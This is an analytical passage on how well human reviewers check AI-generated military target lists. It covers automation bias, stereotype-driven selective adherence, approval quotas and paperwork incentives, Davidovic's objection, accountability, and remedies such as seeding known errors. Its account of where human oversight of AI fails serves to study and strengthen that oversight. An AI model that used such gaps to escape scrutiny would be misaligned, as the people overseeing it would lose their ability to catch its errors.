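People seem to check a machine less when it is usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Rare mistakes are also harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a particular object missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

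Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one program is wrong about 100 names in 1,000 and reviewers catch 40, leaving 60. A better program is wrong about 20 and reviewers catch only two, leaving 18. The better program is safer, but almost all of that safety comes from the software, and reviewers would provide little protection if it suddenly got worse. If an army moved the program to a new city, for example, reviewers who had seen hardly any mistakes might not notice that there were now hundreds.

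Trained professionals can defer heavily to a machine, even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82 to about 45 per cent. Unlike the West Point cadets, the radiologists saw the suggestion before giving any answer. That may explain some of the difference between the two groups, though reading a mammogram is also much harder than matching the shape of a wing.

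People may also show *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands. They found that 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find the effect among 1,345 civil servants, and suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had made officials more careful. The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from military targeting.

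Similarly, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues concluded that the trainees in Australia tended to rate labels as helpful when they agreed with them, even if the label and the trainee were both wrong.

If targeting reviewers behave this way, an average detection rate could hide whom they fail to protect. Suppose software wrongly flags 30 young men and ten older women. Reviewers catch eight of the mistakes about women, because those mistakes look odd, but only three of those about young men. That is 11 of 40 mistakes, or about 28 per cent, yet 27 of the 30 young men remain on the list. The software may also have learned from analysts with the same stereotype, and would then tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are worst at catching.

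### How organisations get approvals from people who have doubts

The Israeli experiments seem hard to reconcile with reports of soldiers in Gaza approving names in seconds. Either those reports describe unusual cases, or soldiers who distrust software in an experiment may still approve what it proposes at work. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about how quickly soldiers approved names, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the rules determined who stayed on the list more than any individual's bias did.

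A reviewer's incentives can produce the same result. Suppose Lieutenant Hale thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a man on her list is a civilian. Investigators discover only one in 20 mistaken strikes, so if she approves him, her chance of getting into trouble is 2 per cent. If she rejects him, there is a 10 per cent chance that her major will hold it against her. Approving him is safer for her, even though she doesn't trust the software too much. If investigators discovered half of all mistaken strikes, approving him would carry a 20 per cent risk, and rejecting him would be safer for her.

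Paperwork can have a similar effect. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a 15-minute form, each rejection uses up the time Hale has for three other names. Requiring proof before she can reject a name also pushes her toward approving it. If a unit ranks its reviewers by how many targets they approve, they have a reason to approve names even when they don't believe the scores.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI. Lushenko's earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), warned that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them. That finding concerns whether to use a technology at all, but it is a reason not to treat an approval as a sign of confidence.

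Workflows can also narrow a commander's options before she knows there was a choice, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. It attributes the problem to doctrine, command climate and the way institutions evaluate people, which together determine whether judgement counts as a duty or as "friction to be minimized". Training the commander to question recommendations would not help much if she never saw the alternatives.

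An army could test whether its reviewers miss mistakes mainly because of their own bias or because of quotas and rankings by giving them the same set of old cases twice, once under the usual quota and rankings and once without them. If the reviewers caught many more mistakes without the quota and rankings, their own bias was not the main problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with teams could test the effect of procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Until someone runs such tests, laboratory results with individuals will be of little use for judging units whose commanders want more targets.

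### Davidovic's objection

If reviewers catch few mistakes, armies' use of them is open to question. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that whether a weapon system works better with a human in the loop is a question of fact. If a system is safer without one, safety cannot justify keeping the human there. This may be true of a ship's defences against fast missiles.

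She also worries that testing itself can weaken human control. Engineers test a system together with its operators, and when the results are poor, they often change the screen or the training until operators accept the right answers. She imagines software that recognises targets better than people do, but that operators distrust whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. The engineers remove the misleading image. The operators then agree with the software and are right more often, but it is doubtful how much control they still have.

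This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a test has 95 right proposals and five wrong ones. With one screen design, operators accept everything and score 95 per cent. With another, they catch four of the five mistakes but also reject ten right proposals, so they score 89 per cent. Engineers who wanted the highest overall accuracy would choose the first design, even though operators using it catch no mistakes. They should instead report how often operators reject wrong proposals and how often they reject right ones, and let a commander decide how to weigh the two.

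Davidovic's argument is strongest for defence against missiles, where a human who hesitates can get the crew killed, and weaker for lists of people. A reviewer who can only remove names cannot add a civilian to the list, so even a mediocre check may save some lives, though it may also remove some fighters. But the check can do harm if it makes others less careful. A commander might accept a looser threshold because she expects reviewers to catch the extra mistakes, and more civilians could die than with no review.

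Davidovic also doubts that choosing one target differs morally from defining a class of targets within an area, if the information is equally good. That condition is hard to meet when civilians are nearby. An officer who defines the area at noon can't know who will be in it at one o'clock, but someone watching then might.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that software may correctly identify someone as a lawful target and still miss reasons not to attack him. A reviewer might notice that he is a frightened conscript throwing away his kit and running home. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Software that finds many more can remove that limit, and reviewers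 who caught every mistake but approved every lawful target would not replace it. These points support human judgement only if reviewers have the information and freedom to use it.

### Could a check serve accountability instead?

A defender of human checks might say that even if reviewers don't make strikes safer, they give victims' families and investigators someone who must answer for each strike. That can be a separate purpose, and the best person to answer for a strike may not be the best person to spot mistakes.

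A check that cannot catch anything serves neither purpose, since Hale's signature on a mistake she could not have discovered only makes her easy to blame. But if she had the evidence and time to catch a mistake and didn't look, she bears some responsibility even though the check failed. Accountability depends on what a careful reviewer could have caught.

Measures that improve safety can also weaken responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on people overseeing a delivery drone. It says that restricting what the overseer can do may prevent more crashes, but also gives that person less control over the outcome and so less responsibility for it. In the extreme case, the overseer becomes a scapegoat. Responsibility then moves to whoever set the restrictions, as it does with limits on an autonomous weapon.

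Accountability can improve safety if people expect to answer for the quality of their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who is judged on how many targets she approves has an incentive to check the machine's output less carefully.

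### What might help reviewers catch more

One remedy is to have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the software's advice. All reviewers in the West Point experiment worked in this order, so its results cannot show how much difference the order made. A 2021 experiment with 199 people by Zana Buçinca and colleagues provides better evidence. They tested designs that made people think before relying on AI, including one that asked for a decision first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less.

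In targeting, hiding the software's score from a reviewer would not conceal its recommendation if her list contained only people it had flagged. The army could mix in people with low scores and ask her to assess everyone from the evidence alone. That would take time, and it could expose a low-scoring civilian to attack if she mistook him for a fighter, so her assessments of low-scoring people should never be able to lead to an attack.

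An army can also plant known mistakes among the proposals and count how many its reviewers reject. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between about 19 and 44 per cent. The army should also count how many sound proposals the reviewers reject, or a unit could improve its score by rejecting everything. Some of the planted mistakes should be proposals to target civilians who fit the local stereotype of a fighter.

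Planting cases carries practical dangers, so they must involve invented people or closed files, and the system must block any that are approved from going further. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Even so, this seems the most useful remedy, because it shows whether the others work. If reviewers caught 10 per cent of planted mistakes with five minutes for each name and 60 per cent with 40 minutes, their commander would know how much her choice of pace affected their ability to catch mistakes.

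The evidence on explanations is less clear. In the Israeli experiments, more information removed the participants' reluctance to rely on the system. *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve proposals could do so for wrong ones as well as right ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. That favours giving Hale the date and source of each record, which she can check, rather than only a list of the signs that raised a man's score.

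Training probably helps, though it is unclear which kind. The nine-country results suggest that general familiarity with AI may not be enough. Many failures may happen because people can't do the task themselves, so practice on realistic cases, with prompt feedback about which proposals were wrong, would address the problem more directly. Wood and Rebera would also train character and practical judgement, which they think no set of rules can fully capture, and they treat judgement as a limited resource. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports three pilot studies of exercises that help overseers reflect on the moral side of their work. Both proposals are reasonable, but an army would still need to plant mistakes among the machine's proposals to learn whether the training improves detection.

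No experiment seems to have tested whether protecting reviewers who refuse makes targeting safer. The argument for it rests on incentives like Hale's. Her major should not be able to see her individual approval rate or remove her for rejecting too many names, and someone outside his chain of command should assess the quality of her decisions. She would still need to give reasons, since unconditional protection could also cover a reviewer who rejected names at random to finish early. A unit could test the protection by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing how many planted mistakes and how many sound proposals each half rejected.
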